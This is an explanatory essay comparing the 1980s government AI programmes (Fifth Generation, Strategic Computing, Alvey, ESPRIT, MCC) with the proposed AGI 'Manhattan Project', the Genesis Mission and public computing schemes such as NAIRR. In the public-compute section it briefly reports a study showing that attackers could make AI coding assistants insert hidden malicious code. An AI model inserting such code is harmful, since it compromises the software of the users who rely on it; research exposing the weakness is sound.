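Alvey shows how the conversion works. The government planned to spend £200 million over five years, or £40 million a year, which was about $60 million at the period's average exchange rate of about $1.50 to the pound. American consumer prices in 2025 were about 2.9 times as high as in 1986, the middle of the programme, so the planned annual spending was about $175 million in 2025 prices.

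| Programme | Public money per year | Average exchange rate | Dollars per year at the time | Price rise to 2025 | 2025 dollars per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | 4.9 billion yen | 160 yen to the dollar | 31 million | × 2.7 | 85 million |
| Strategic Computing, 1984–1993 | $100 million | | 100 million | × 2.7 | 270 million |
| Alvey, 1983–1988 | £40 million | $1.50 to the pound | 60 million | × 2.9 | 175 million |
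| ESPRIT, 1984–1993 | 235 million ECU | $1.10 to the ECU | 260 million | × 2.7 | 700 million |

The yen exchange rate gives more weight to the years after 1985, when MITI spent most of the money and the yen was stronger. The ESPRIT figure is half of the programme's total cost, because companies paid the other half. Alvey's figure is probably too high, since a minister told Parliament in December 1988 that the programme would run until 1991–92 (Hansard, 1988). If the same money lasted nine years, the annual sum was nearer $100 million.

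IBM alone spent about $4.7 billion on research, development and engineering in 1985, or $14 billion in 2025 prices. That is more than ten times the annual cost of all four programmes together. Most of IBM's budget went on developing products, so the gap in research spending alone was smaller. But the programmes were supposed to change which products the industry made, so IBM's whole budget is the right comparison.

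The same money was large compared with the budgets of AI researchers. By the National Research Council's figures, federal funding for AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and Strategic Computing supplied about two-fifths of the total over those five years. These figures probably overstate the programme's spending on AI, because the $49 million attributed to it for 1984 is almost its entire budget for that year, which also paid for chips and computers. Even so, a government could easily change what AI researchers worked on with sums that hardly mattered to the computer industry.

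### How well each programme steered

In the table below, "good" means that a programme largely succeeded at that form of steering, "fair" means that it had mixed results, and "poor" means that it mostly failed.

| Programme | Paying for research | Choosing the technical route | Making the parts fit | Getting results used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Good | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Strategic Computing | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |
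| Alvey | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| ESPRIT | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor |

Funding research was the easiest way for governments to steer AI. Every programme supported researchers for at least five years, although Strategic Computing's budget was cut and Alvey ended sooner than its directors had expected.

ICOT gets the lowest rating for its technical route because it kept building special processors after ordinary ones had begun to overtake them. DARPA made bad choices too, such as the general expert-system shell, but it backed several designs for parallel computers and expanded the ones that worked. Alvey and ESPRIT spread their money over several fields. This protected them from any single bad decision, mainly because they left many decisions to companies.

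ICOT was a single institute using one programming language, so its parts fit together far better than those of DARPA's scattered contractors. But a government that wants the parts to fit has to choose a common design early, when it knows least about which design is best.

The programmes most often failed at getting their results used. Strategic Computing did better than the others because some of its researchers had users nearby, such as the naval officers who tested the battle-management software at Pearl Harbor. In Europe, programme managers hoped that companies would later turn shared research into products, but many did not.

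### MCC, a consortium without a government plan

American companies also organised their own response. In late 1982 several founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which settled in Austin, Texas, the following year. The early members included Control Data, Digital Equipment, Honeywell, Motorola, NCR and Sperry, but not IBM. They put Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral and former director of the National Security Agency, in charge. MCC worked on chip packaging, software engineering, design tools and advanced computers, including AI, and for many years it accepted no government funding.

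MCC still needed some help from government. Rival companies that did research together risked lawsuits under American antitrust law, until Congress reduced that risk with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. The University of Texas, a public university, also offered land for MCC's building.

John McCarthy's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) called MCC a "welcome trend" because the federal government had until recently funded almost all basic research in computing. He worried that if the government imposed a single plan on industry, the group with the best political skills would get its ideas adopted. MCC offered a way to fund long-term research without such a plan.

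Its best-known project, Cyc, tried to give computers common sense, a subject nobody at ICOT was studying. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 and had people write common sense down, one fact or rule at a time. A program like the gardener's could then look up the fact that plastic plants have no living roots and stop recommending new pots for them. The number of such facts turned out to be enormous, and Lenat's team was still adding them in the mid-1990s, when Cyc left MCC and became a separate company, Cycorp. Cyc found some specialised customers but never became a general store of common sense for other programs.

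Many of MCC's early members made mainframe computers, and that business was in trouble by the late 1980s. Companies under financial pressure had little patience for research that might take ten years, so MCC moved towards work with quicker returns. It also admitted a wider range of members, including government agencies. Fourteen companies grew out of it, but its board voted to dissolve it in June 2000.

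No officials chose MCC's technical route, and no legislature voted on its budget every year. Its members paid for the research and could use the results. It still committed heavily to hand-written knowledge, which didn't work out as hoped, and had trouble getting companies to wait for results. One consortium can't prove much, but its record suggests that government control was not the main reason the public programmes fell short.

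### Why the programmes fell short

McCarthy argued in 1983 that nobody can schedule a scientific discovery, and Roland and Shiman reached much the same conclusion about Strategic Computing. They wrote that when components have yet to be invented, "no rational plan can hope to connect them in advance". They suggest that DARPA may fail in about 85% of its attempts, which would make any product that depends on several inventions very unlikely to succeed.

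Speech recognition is the main evidence against this explanation, because researchers met DARPA's target on time. But they were improving a known method, hidden Markov models, while the land vehicle needed a vision method that nobody had yet developed. McCarthy's argument therefore holds for discoveries, but it does not rule out setting deadlines for improving known methods. It also does little to explain Alvey, whose researchers largely met their technical objectives while British industry continued to decline.

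Another explanation, that officials backed the wrong technology, can't account for what happened to Alvey and ESPRIT, which divided their money among several technologies. ICOT's special processors are the clearest example of such a mistake. McCarthy gave an older example, the government's refusal in 1960 to support the approach that led to the integrated circuits of 1983. But even at ICOT, better hardware might not have been enough, because few people took up the project's language when KLIC finally let them run it on ordinary computers.

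Gwern thinks the time was "not ripe" and that the managers and their quarrels had little to do with the failures, because the technology either didn't work or needed more computing power than anyone had. This explanation is hard to test unless someone specifies what was missing and whether the technology worked once the missing part arrived. It fits self-driving vehicles, whose development Gwern traces from DARPA's vehicles of the 1980s through the agency's later Grand Challenge races to Waymo's driverless taxis.

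Neither general expert systems nor gallium arsenide, a material for faster chips that DARPA also supported, can fairly be described as a good idea that came early. Computers became far faster than the planners of 1983 had asked for, but as Gwern acknowledges, expert systems still ran into the combinatorial explosion, and writing down a specialist's knowledge stayed slow and difficult. Gallium arsenide has not replaced silicon in computers, despite decades of commercial interest since then.

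Oakley blamed weak demand for Alvey's disappointing results, and the same explanation fits the Army's lack of interest in the land vehicle, but the American market for expert systems is evidence against it. The National Research Council reports that Strategic Computing attracted a great deal of venture capital and industrial investment to AI, and that new companies rushed to sell expert systems and Lisp machines. These companies had plenty of customers at first, but lost them when the customers discovered the limits of expert systems and could buy cheaper workstations, especially from Sun Microsystems. Sun had grown out of research that DARPA sponsored, so the agency had helped to pay for both the Lisp machines and the workstations that replaced them.

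Unstable management is the least convincing of the general explanations. Roland and Shiman thought the turnover at DARPA was enough by itself to disrupt such an ambitious plan, and it certainly made coordination harder. But ICOT fell well short of its aims even though Fuchi led its research throughout and had a clear idea of what he wanted, and DARPA's speech researchers succeeded under the same changing directors as the rest of the programme.

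These explanations apply to different kinds of failure. Missing discoveries best explain why some products, such as the land vehicle, never worked. Weak demand better explains why research that met its targets went unused, which was the usual problem in Europe. ICOT's hardware was a bad choice, at least by the final stage. None of the cases shows that steadier management would have been enough.

### The public money that built computing

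The strongest evidence that governments can steer computing comes from *Funding a Revolution*, a National Research Council report that credits federal money with financing most early US digital computers. The report also describes public support for the Internet, time-sharing (which lets many people use one computer at once) and relational databases (which store information in linked tables).

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that mainly funds university research, paid for early, small-scale work on time-sharing at MIT, where the first system connected 24 terminals by 1964. DARPA built on this with Project MAC, which received $25 million between 1963 and 1970 and produced a system that eventually supported 1,000 users. Researchers had shown that time-sharing worked before DARPA spent most of this money.

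Ted Codd did the early work on relational databases at IBM, a private company that saw them as a threat to the database products it already sold. Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong at Berkeley wanted to build a relational database, but DARPA and the Office of Naval Research turned Stonebraker down because the Defense Department was already funding other database research. The NSF and two other military offices then supported the work, according to the National Research Council. The Berkeley group gave away its source code, and Stonebraker started a company to sell the technology.

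Such successes had at least three advantages over the 1980s programmes. Researchers could try a second agency if the first refused, but ICOT had one source of money and Alvey combined the budgets of three public bodies under one directorate. Agencies could start small and spend more after a success, while DARPA promised Congress a complete set of products before it had most of the parts. Many of the people who built time-sharing systems and early networks used them every day, so they noticed problems quickly, whereas ICOT's parallel machines had few users outside the project.

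The United States had also spent decades training computer scientists. Federal agencies have supplied about 70% of the money for university research in computer science since 1973, and the number of new doctorates in the field rose from 19 in 1966 to more than 900 in 1995. Alvey's managers tried to expand research quickly in Britain, which was already short of computing graduates.

The National Research Council also praises flexible programme managers, collaboration between universities and industry, and a mix of basic research and large systems. Strategic Computing had all of these, so they aren't enough to ensure success. The council drew its lessons mostly from technologies that had done well, so failed projects may share some of the features it praises. It also acknowledges that the personal computer came mostly from private companies such as Xerox and Apple, with some help from earlier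 public research.

SAGE is an awkward example for the council's argument. The council counts it as a success, though the warning system was soon obsolete, because of the engineers it trained and the technology it left behind. By the same standard, ICOT deserves considerable credit for its young engineers, and DARPA for its parallel computers. Roland and Shiman similarly think Strategic Computing probably spent its money as effectively as any government research programme and better than most.

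In 1983, Strategic Computing's planners wanted to connect everything from chips to self-driving vehicles, but the programme barely included computer networking, the most important technology in DARPA's portfolio. Barry Leiner, who managed the agency's work on computer networks, chose to keep it outside the programme. Gwern explains that Leiner didn't need the extra money and feared the attention of politicians looking for something to cut. Networking became part of the programme only in the late 1980s, when the NSF had already taken the lead, and the internet developed largely without Strategic Computing's planners.

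### Neural networks outside the plans

Neural networks, which learn from examples, are the basis of today's leading AI systems, but they had almost no place in the original plans of the 1980s programmes. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, partly blame a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. The book suggested that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections were hopelessly limited, and nobody yet had a good method for training more layers. American funding largely stopped for about fifteen years. In 1986, when all four programmes were already under way, several groups published such a method, back-propagation, which works backwards through the layers from a network's errors to correct the connections.

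DARPA took up neural networks in 1987, through its Tactical Technology Office rather than the computing office that ran Strategic Computing. Jasper Lupo, the official responsible, asked researchers for short papers and received almost 300. He then commissioned MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989). The study's members interviewed hundreds of people over five months. About 2,000 people had attended a conference on neural networks in the summer of 1987, and engineers at many companies were meeting in their lunch hours to study them. Government agencies had only begun to fund the research "at low levels".

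The physicist Richard Feynman asked the study's members what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other methods did the same job. Few people had asked such blunt questions about expert systems when governments were planning the programmes of the early 1980s.

In November 1988 the Pentagon announced that DARPA would spend $33 million over 17 months, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. That is about $23 million a year, less than a quarter of Strategic Computing's average. *Military Funding*, a student web page, says that DARPA had proposed $390 million over eight years, or about $49 million a year. If so, the first phase was funded at roughly half the proposed rate. DARPA planned to review the results before committing more.

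The work lasted eight years. Alspector and Dietterich report that neural networks showed "clear superiority" in tests on speech, sonar signals and military target recognition. DARPA supported their article and Alspector had served on one of the study's panels, so they are not neutral judges. In the 1990s, other learning methods with firmer mathematical foundations overtook neural networks, and funding fell again. DARPA started a programme on deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, in 2009. Three years later, a deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures won an annual image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

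Neural networks therefore did receive public support in this period, but it came late and was small compared with the main programmes. More money in 1983 would probably not have made them useful much sooner. Alspector and Dietterich attribute the long delay largely to a lack of computing power. Gwern cites Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, who said the computers and datasets had both been thousands of times too small. This limits how much anyone can blame the planners for backing logic and expert systems, because even neural networks, which eventually succeeded, could not have met their deadlines.

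Neural network researchers also repeated ICOT's experience with hardware. DARPA supported special chips for them around 1990, and Intel developed its own, but ordinary digital chips improved so quickly that the special ones became unnecessary. Graphics chips finally made deep learning practical, and manufacturers could keep improving them because millions of people bought them to play video games. Public money also helped indirectly through MOSIS, the shared chip service, which according to Gwern was involved in early work on the Geometry Engine, a pioneering graphics chip. MOSIS accepted designs from researchers with many different aims, so its managers could support this work without having to predict the future of AI.

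## The call for an AI "Manhattan Project" and the Genesis Mission

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The original Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The proposal appears in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's annual report to Congress, and is far more ambitious than any of the AI programmes of the 1980s.

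The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every area of thought, but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first criterion but not the second, so officials could not have said when the programme was finished.

The commission proposed that Congress fund and authorise multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the Defense Department give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. In the original Manhattan Project, the government owned the bomb factories and decided what the scientists worked on. The commission's version was closer to a very large set of contracts, with no stated budget, deadline or technical route. Congress has not set up such a programme.

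### The evidence about China

The commission had good evidence that the Chinese state was spending heavily on the industries AI depends on. It cited an estimate that state-led investment in chips had passed $150 billion since 2014, and another state-backed fund had just raised $47.5 billion. In 2023, ministries set a target of raising China's total computing power by half in two years. In July 2017, two months after Google's AlphaGo program beat the best Chinese player at the board game Go, the State Council, China's cabinet, had adopted a plan for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030.

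Much of the commission's other evidence suggested that China was behind. Chinese firms trailed by about five years in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Programmers complained of bugs in the software for Huawei's AI chips. The commission judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power, cloud services and AI models. It also quoted researchers who found that most Chinese "guidance funds", which mix state and private capital, fell short because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and poor management.

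None of this shows that China had a state project to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the commission mentioned AGI only in its recommendation. The 2017 plan was mostly an industrial policy, with targets such as a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion, by 2030. There is some evidence for such a project. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to a kind of AI whose Chinese name can mean either "AGI" or "general-purpose AI". Beijing also has a state-backed institute for general AI, though the institute does not build the country's leading models.

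Later plans have continued to stress the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, which set targets for over 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices among people and firms by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. China's leading models come from companies, including DeepSeek, which a hedge fund's founder set up, the online retailer Alibaba, and the start-up Moonshot AI. By late 2026 the best models that anyone could download and run were Chinese, though they were some months behind the strongest American models.

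The line between state and company is less clear in China than in America, and the commission called some of the efforts only "ostensibly private". Zhipu, another leading developer, grew out of Tsinghua University and has taken money from local government funds. A secret project is also possible. The commission doubted that China could make enough advanced chips for the whole commercial market, but noted that national security uses would require only a fraction of that number.

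The public evidence still fits strong competition from Chinese companies much better than a race between two governments. Advocates of a large American response inferred China's goal from its general ambition and spending, as advocates did with Japan in 1983. The mistake could do more harm this time, because an openly declared American race to AGI would give Chinese leaders a reason to start one.

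### How large a national training run could be

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over its training data. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how many operations a national project could run, but did not recommend such a project. They work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They assumed that the government would pool private companies' chips and spend the same share of national output as large past projects. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American output, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and the Apollo programme took 0.8%, or $244 billion.

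Their calculation for the larger sum runs as follows:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware. Chips give 30% more computing per dollar each year, so the three years buy as much as 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 years would at the starting price. That is about $780 billion worth of hardware.
2. Each dollar buys 22 billion operations per second, which gives a total of 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.
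3. The chips run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and achieve 40% of their full speed. Using less precise numbers doubles the speed. The result is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

Berg and Ho checked this against the sales of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. If those sales kept growing as before, a project with most of the American chips would have the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100 processors and could run 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

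Such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants larger than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. But American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government has emergency powers to direct power and equipment to a project it considers vital. Berg and Ho concluded that chips would run short before electricity did.

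Part of the gain would come from merging the companies' chips, which Berg and Ho thought would bring progress forward by about a year without much other help. Merging also has a drawback that they did not try to estimate. One giant training run commits most of the country's computing power to a single design, as ICOT committed itself to a single language, whereas companies with separate chips can try different methods.

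They acknowledged other weaknesses. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might prompt the project but would also cut off its supplies. Buying on this scale would raise prices. Engineers also need months of smaller trial runs before a very large one, and money does little to shorten them. Above all, the estimate covers only computing power, not what the resulting system could do or whether it would count as AGI.

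### The argument for an Apollo-style programme

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Matt Chessen and Craig Martell (2025) agreed that America might need a vast AGI programme but thought the commission had chosen the wrong model. They preferred Apollo, which was public and led by civilians. Chessen is a former diplomat who works at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer.

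They argued that secrecy would reduce public trust in the programme. Nuclear power has killed very few people in the United States, but its association with the bomb made people afraid of it and slowed its spread. They also pointed out that AGI, unlike a bomb, would have a great many uses, so the country that spreads it through its whole economy will gain the most. And China might win a contest to build power stations and data centres. It planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was expanding its power generation five times as fast as America.

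Their programme would therefore include offices to help small firms adopt AI, like the agricultural extension services that bring new methods to farmers. It would pay for safety research, shared data and new power stations, and for technical approaches that companies neglect. American diplomats would try to keep competition with China from becoming dangerous.

When John McCarthy warned against an Apollo project for AI in 1983, he was objecting to its rigid engineering plan. Chessen and Martell admire Apollo's openness and spin-offs, and they would fund competing methods, much as McCarthy wanted. But this gives up the single goal that made Apollo manageable, because anyone could see whether NASA had reached it. Apollo is also an odd model for avoiding a race, since the United States began it to beat the Soviet Union.

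### What the Genesis Mission is

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. The Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, leads the work. The mission's director is Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM. Officials have compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, MeriTalk reports, and the department has begun to call its tools "Super Intelligence". But the department is paying researchers to use AI on problems in physics, energy and biology, and has not set out to build AGI.

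At the centre is the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that is supposed to connect researchers with data, computing power, AI models and laboratories. Suppose a team wants a molecule that separates rare-earth metals from ore:

1. An AI model trained on earlier experiments proposes thousands of candidates.
2. A supercomputer simulates them and rejects most.
3. A robotic laboratory makes the best few and tests them.
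4. The results go back into the model, which proposes better candidates.

Each of these steps was possible before Genesis, but researchers often had to move data by hand between different organisations' machines. Gil calls the connected version an "Internet of Science".

*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the department awarded its first $320 million in December 2025, largely to its own laboratories. The awards included $30 million to Argonne National Laboratory for a consortium to develop scientific AI models. Other awards went towards the American Science Cloud, which is to store models and data and distribute them to researchers. *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (insideHPC, 2025) calls the cloud the cornerstone of the platform.

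The department published a list of 26 national challenges in February 2026, including nuclear energy and fusion, and in March it invited teams to apply for funding to work on them. It received over 5,000 applications and on 22 July announced 278 projects, roughly one for every 18 applications. According to GovConWire, universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. Large firms therefore have a much smaller formal role than they had in Alvey or ESPRIT.

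On the same day, the White House added 18 challenges, most of which involve several agencies. They range from finding the causes of chronic disease to designing parts for nuclear weapons. *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2026) says that more than 15 agencies will contribute.

### How much of the money is new

Officials and journalists have attached several sums to Genesis, and these cover different things.

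| Sum | What it consists of | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million | First awards, mostly to national laboratories | Announced December 2025 |
| $293 million | Grants on offer in the 2026 call for projects | Nine months or three years per project |
| Over $5 billion | Commitments by more than 15 agencies | No common period |
| $2.5 billion | Commitments by industry, largely in kind | Not stated |
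| Up to $467.8 million | The Senate committee's draft for three Energy Department offices | Fiscal year 2027 |

Skinner (2026), writing for a group that follows science policy, reported that the 278 projects would share up to $5 billion, but seems to have combined two announcements from the same day. Sharing that sum would give each project an average of $18 million, but the smaller grants are worth $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months and the larger ones $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, a post by a company that sells grant-writing software. The biggest award, for nuclear reactors, is $60 million over three years.

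According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), the department added 12 large awards worth $159 million and six small ones in October, and now counts 297 projects. With the reactor award, the large grants total $219 million. If the other 284 projects all have small grants, they add between $142 million and $213 million, bringing the total to about $360 million to $430 million, more than half of it spread over three years.

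The $5 billion is the White House's figure for everything the agencies have promised, including grants, datasets and the use of research facilities. GovConWire lists some of these commitments. The NSF committed $380 million to automated laboratories, over $80 million to data infrastructure and up to $100 million to datasets. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027. These items add up to about $2.1 billion. The 2027 defence money, more than a quarter of the $5 billion, depended on a budget for a year that had not yet begun.

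Company contributions are even harder to value, because a company can price donated services at what it charges customers, although spare computing time costs it far less. In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million from partners in computing credits, access to models, cloud services, expertise and some direct funding. By November the figure for industry was $2.5 billion.

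Very little of the federal money is clearly new. The first $320 million came from Trump's 2025 tax law and other Energy Department appropriations. The tax law set aside $150 million for scientific AI models, so more than half of the first awards probably came from ordinary budgets. Six existing Energy Department offices are paying for the 2026 projects, according to *The Genesis Mission*, the New Jersey Institute of Technology's guide for applicants.

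This has led to complaints that Genesis is displacing other science. Almeida (2026), also writing for Granted AI, reported that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories faced cuts of about a third in 2026, although Congress had kept the budget of the department's Office of Science fairly steady. Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil disputes that his office is diverting research funds. Almeida's employer has an interest in worrying grant applicants, and Gil in reassuring them. Almeida and Gil may also be counting differently, because an official can classify an AI project in nuclear physics as nuclear physics. But an office that spends more on AI without a larger budget has to spend less on something else.

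The administration's plans for 2027 make it more likely that Genesis will displace other research. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged that overall federal research funding was set to fall (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). For the NSF, the White House proposed a budget cut of 55%, according to Tech Policy Press, while counting several hundred million dollars of NSF money towards Genesis. It also asked Congress to end the Energy Department's funding for atmospheric system research, the American Institute of Physics reports. British ministers likewise presented Alvey as a national response to Japan while paying for it from existing allocations.

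Congress has offered less money than the White House hoped. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's new AI and quantum office. At the end of November 2026 the department was still spending at the previous year's level, under a temporary law due to expire on 11 December. The $467.8 million in the Senate committee's draft would be about 1.7 times Strategic Computing's annual cost in 2025 prices, but about 0.2% of the annual sum in Berg and Ho's calculation, so the comparison with Apollo does not extend to scale.

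### Doubling research productivity

The mission's main goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade, which would require growth of about 7.2% a year. The Energy Department describes the goal as doubling the "productivity and impact" of science and engineering, but the White House describes it as doubling "R&D output".

Doubling productivity and doubling output are different goals, because productivity is output divided by cost. A field that produces 100 useful results a year for $100 million would double its productivity if Congress halved its budget and researchers still produced 100 results. If Congress instead doubled the budget and researchers produced 200 results, output would double but productivity would not change. Federal research spending is expected to fall, so officials could meet the productivity goal without doubling output.

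Either version needs a measure of output. The usual measures are counts of papers and patent applications, but AI makes both quicker to write, so the counts could double even if discoveries did not. Counting only important discoveries avoids this problem, but scientists often need decades to agree on which ones mattered. The department has also not published a baseline for measuring a doubling.

Gil offered more specific targets in Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026): quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s and a trained workforce of 100,000 within ten years. Outsiders can check at least the first two, but private companies were already working towards both, so success would not show how much Genesis had added. According to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*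 (2026), Gil also counts new AI models designed for science as a sign of progress. Researchers still have to discover something with those models.

The reactor project, led by Idaho National Laboratory, has a clearer target. It aims to halve both the time needed to develop a reactor and the cost of operating one, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). Engineers could compare both measures with those of past reactors, but a three-year award will end long before anyone knows what a new reactor costs to run.

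The department could still learn what its grants added by following, for several years, the teams it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected. With more than 5,000 applications, there must be many rejected teams that were almost as good as the accepted ones, so the difference between the two groups' results would be a fair estimate of the grants' effect. Evaluators of the 1980s programmes never had such a comparison. It would work best if officials chose the measures now, before anyone knows which ones will make the programme look good, as DARPA did in its second round of speech research.

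### Who makes the parts fit

*The Genesis Mission*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the programme as a bet on the government's capacity to coordinate as well as on AI. Genesis combines the two approaches that Kahn and Cooper argued over at DARPA. The platform is technology push, since the department is building it for uses that nobody can fully foresee, and the challenges are demand pull. Gil is responsible for both, which gives him a better chance of connecting them than Kahn or Cooper had.

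His authority is strongest inside the Energy Department. The White House says it leads the mission, and the other agencies control their own budgets and data. Even within the department, the new AI and quantum office is separate from the Office of Science, which pays for most of the basic research. Cho reported fears that the Office of Science, with its $8.2 billion a year, would shrink as new offices took over parts of its work.

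Genesis has two important advantages over Strategic Computing, though. It starts with working AI models, supercomputers and large collections of data, whereas DARPA's land vehicle depended on several missing technologies. Most Genesis projects can also succeed separately, so if the team designing enzymes fails, the team designing microchips for use in space can carry on.

Datasets are probably the hardest things to connect. Laboratories have recorded their experiments in different formats for decades, often without the details a model would need to compare them. Gil told Wilkinson that making this data ready for AI still required "a huge amount of effort". The work is slow and earns scientists little credit, much like adapting one laboratory's vision program for another's computer in the 1980s. Some projects tackle the problem within one field, such as one led by Lawrence Berkeley National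 Laboratory to build a common AI system for designing and running particle accelerators at several laboratories.

Genesis also depends on companies for much of its AI. Their gifts let researchers use strong models cheaply, but the companies decide how to develop those models and can change the terms of access. The department has released some models that anyone can download, which reduces this dependence, but it does not control enough computing power to replace the companies' best models. Gil has spoken publicly about the government's shortage of AI supercomputers. University scientists outside Genesis rely on a separate programme, the National AI Research Resource, for computing time.

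The schedule is another risk. Gil calls Genesis a "decade-long endeavor", but it rests on an executive order that the next president could withdraw in January 2029. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he said the mission needed more money from Congress and a bipartisan law. Within about two years, Strategic Computing lost the three people who had shaped its plan. A law would give Genesis some protection against a similar loss, but it would not protect the budget, which Congress votes on every year.

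### The first year

In the executive order, Trump told the department to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, one of the few targets due soon enough to test. FedScoop reported in February that Gil had promised to show a "minimum viable product", a first version with just enough features to be useful. By the first anniversary the department had unveiled the platform, chosen its projects and expanded its consortium of partners to around 70 organisations. It had also signed a $1 billion partnership with Japan, according to the Department of Energy. One of the Japanese partners is the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, the successor to MITI.

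These achievements are organisational, and it is too early to expect many scientific results from projects that began in the second half of 2026. Gil has said that the teams with large grants "have already demonstrated what is possible", but they did that work before receiving the grants, so it did not result from the funding.

The timetable for the small grants may create a problem that DARPA's contractors also faced. Teams have nine months for their work, but those that want one of the larger three-year grants must apply by 17 December 2026. That is less than five months after the department announced the first 278 projects, and ten weeks after it announced the last six. These teams therefore have good reason to show something they already know will work.

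## Public computing for AI researchers

Public compute is computing power that a government pays for or arranges for researchers. The Genesis platform supplies some, mainly for the government's chosen challenges. The schemes in this section are open to a much wider range of projects, so researchers choose most of the questions and officials mainly decide who gets time on the machines. DARPA's MOSIS chip service worked in a similar way in the 1980s.

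Supporters of public compute usually argue first that it would give more researchers access to chips. Large AI experiments need hundreds or thousands of expensive chips, which few universities can afford. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the task force that designed America's scheme warned that this "access divide" restricts who does AI research and which ideas they try. Without public machines, a student with a promising method may have to join a company to test it.

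Independent researchers can also check what companies sell. A group at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used public computing time to show that attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. Northeastern University is building a service that will let outsiders study the internal workings of large language models. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes both projects.

Companies also neglect work with few paying customers. A group at University College London is using Britain's largest public AI supercomputer to build language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*.

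### From application to machine time

Researchers usually apply for GPU hours instead of money. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most AI work, and one GPU hour is one hour on one chip. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, explain the American procedure:

1. A team submits a proposal of up to three pages, with a calculation of the computing time it needs.
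2. At least two reviewers assess it, in rounds held about once a month.
3. A committee with members from every organisation that supplies machines matches the successful projects to machines. It can reduce a request or offer a different machine.
4. The team hears the result within three months and gets access one to three weeks later.
5. The team has 12 months to use its time. It must report on its progress and make its results openly available.

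In one example, a teacher wants each of 150 students to use a large GPU for ten hours a week for two weeks, which comes to 150 × 10 × 2 = 3,000 GPU hours. Each GPU hour on that machine uses 32 units, so the teacher applies for 96,000 units.

Users then share the machine through a scheduler, a program that starts each job when enough chips are free. If a user of Zenith, a new machine at Cambridge, requests one GPU for ten minutes, the scheduler adds 16 ordinary processor cores and counts a sixth of a GPU hour against the project, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*.

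The American reviewers look for experienced teams that can start at once. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage, although the scheme exists partly for them. Since about the start of 2026, newcomers have been able to request a small trial allocation lasting up to three months and get an answer within two weeks.

### America's National AI Research Resource

In a 2020 law, Congress asked for a study of a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The task force that carried out the study recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. In January 2024 the NSF instead began a pilot that relied on existing federal machines and gifts from companies.

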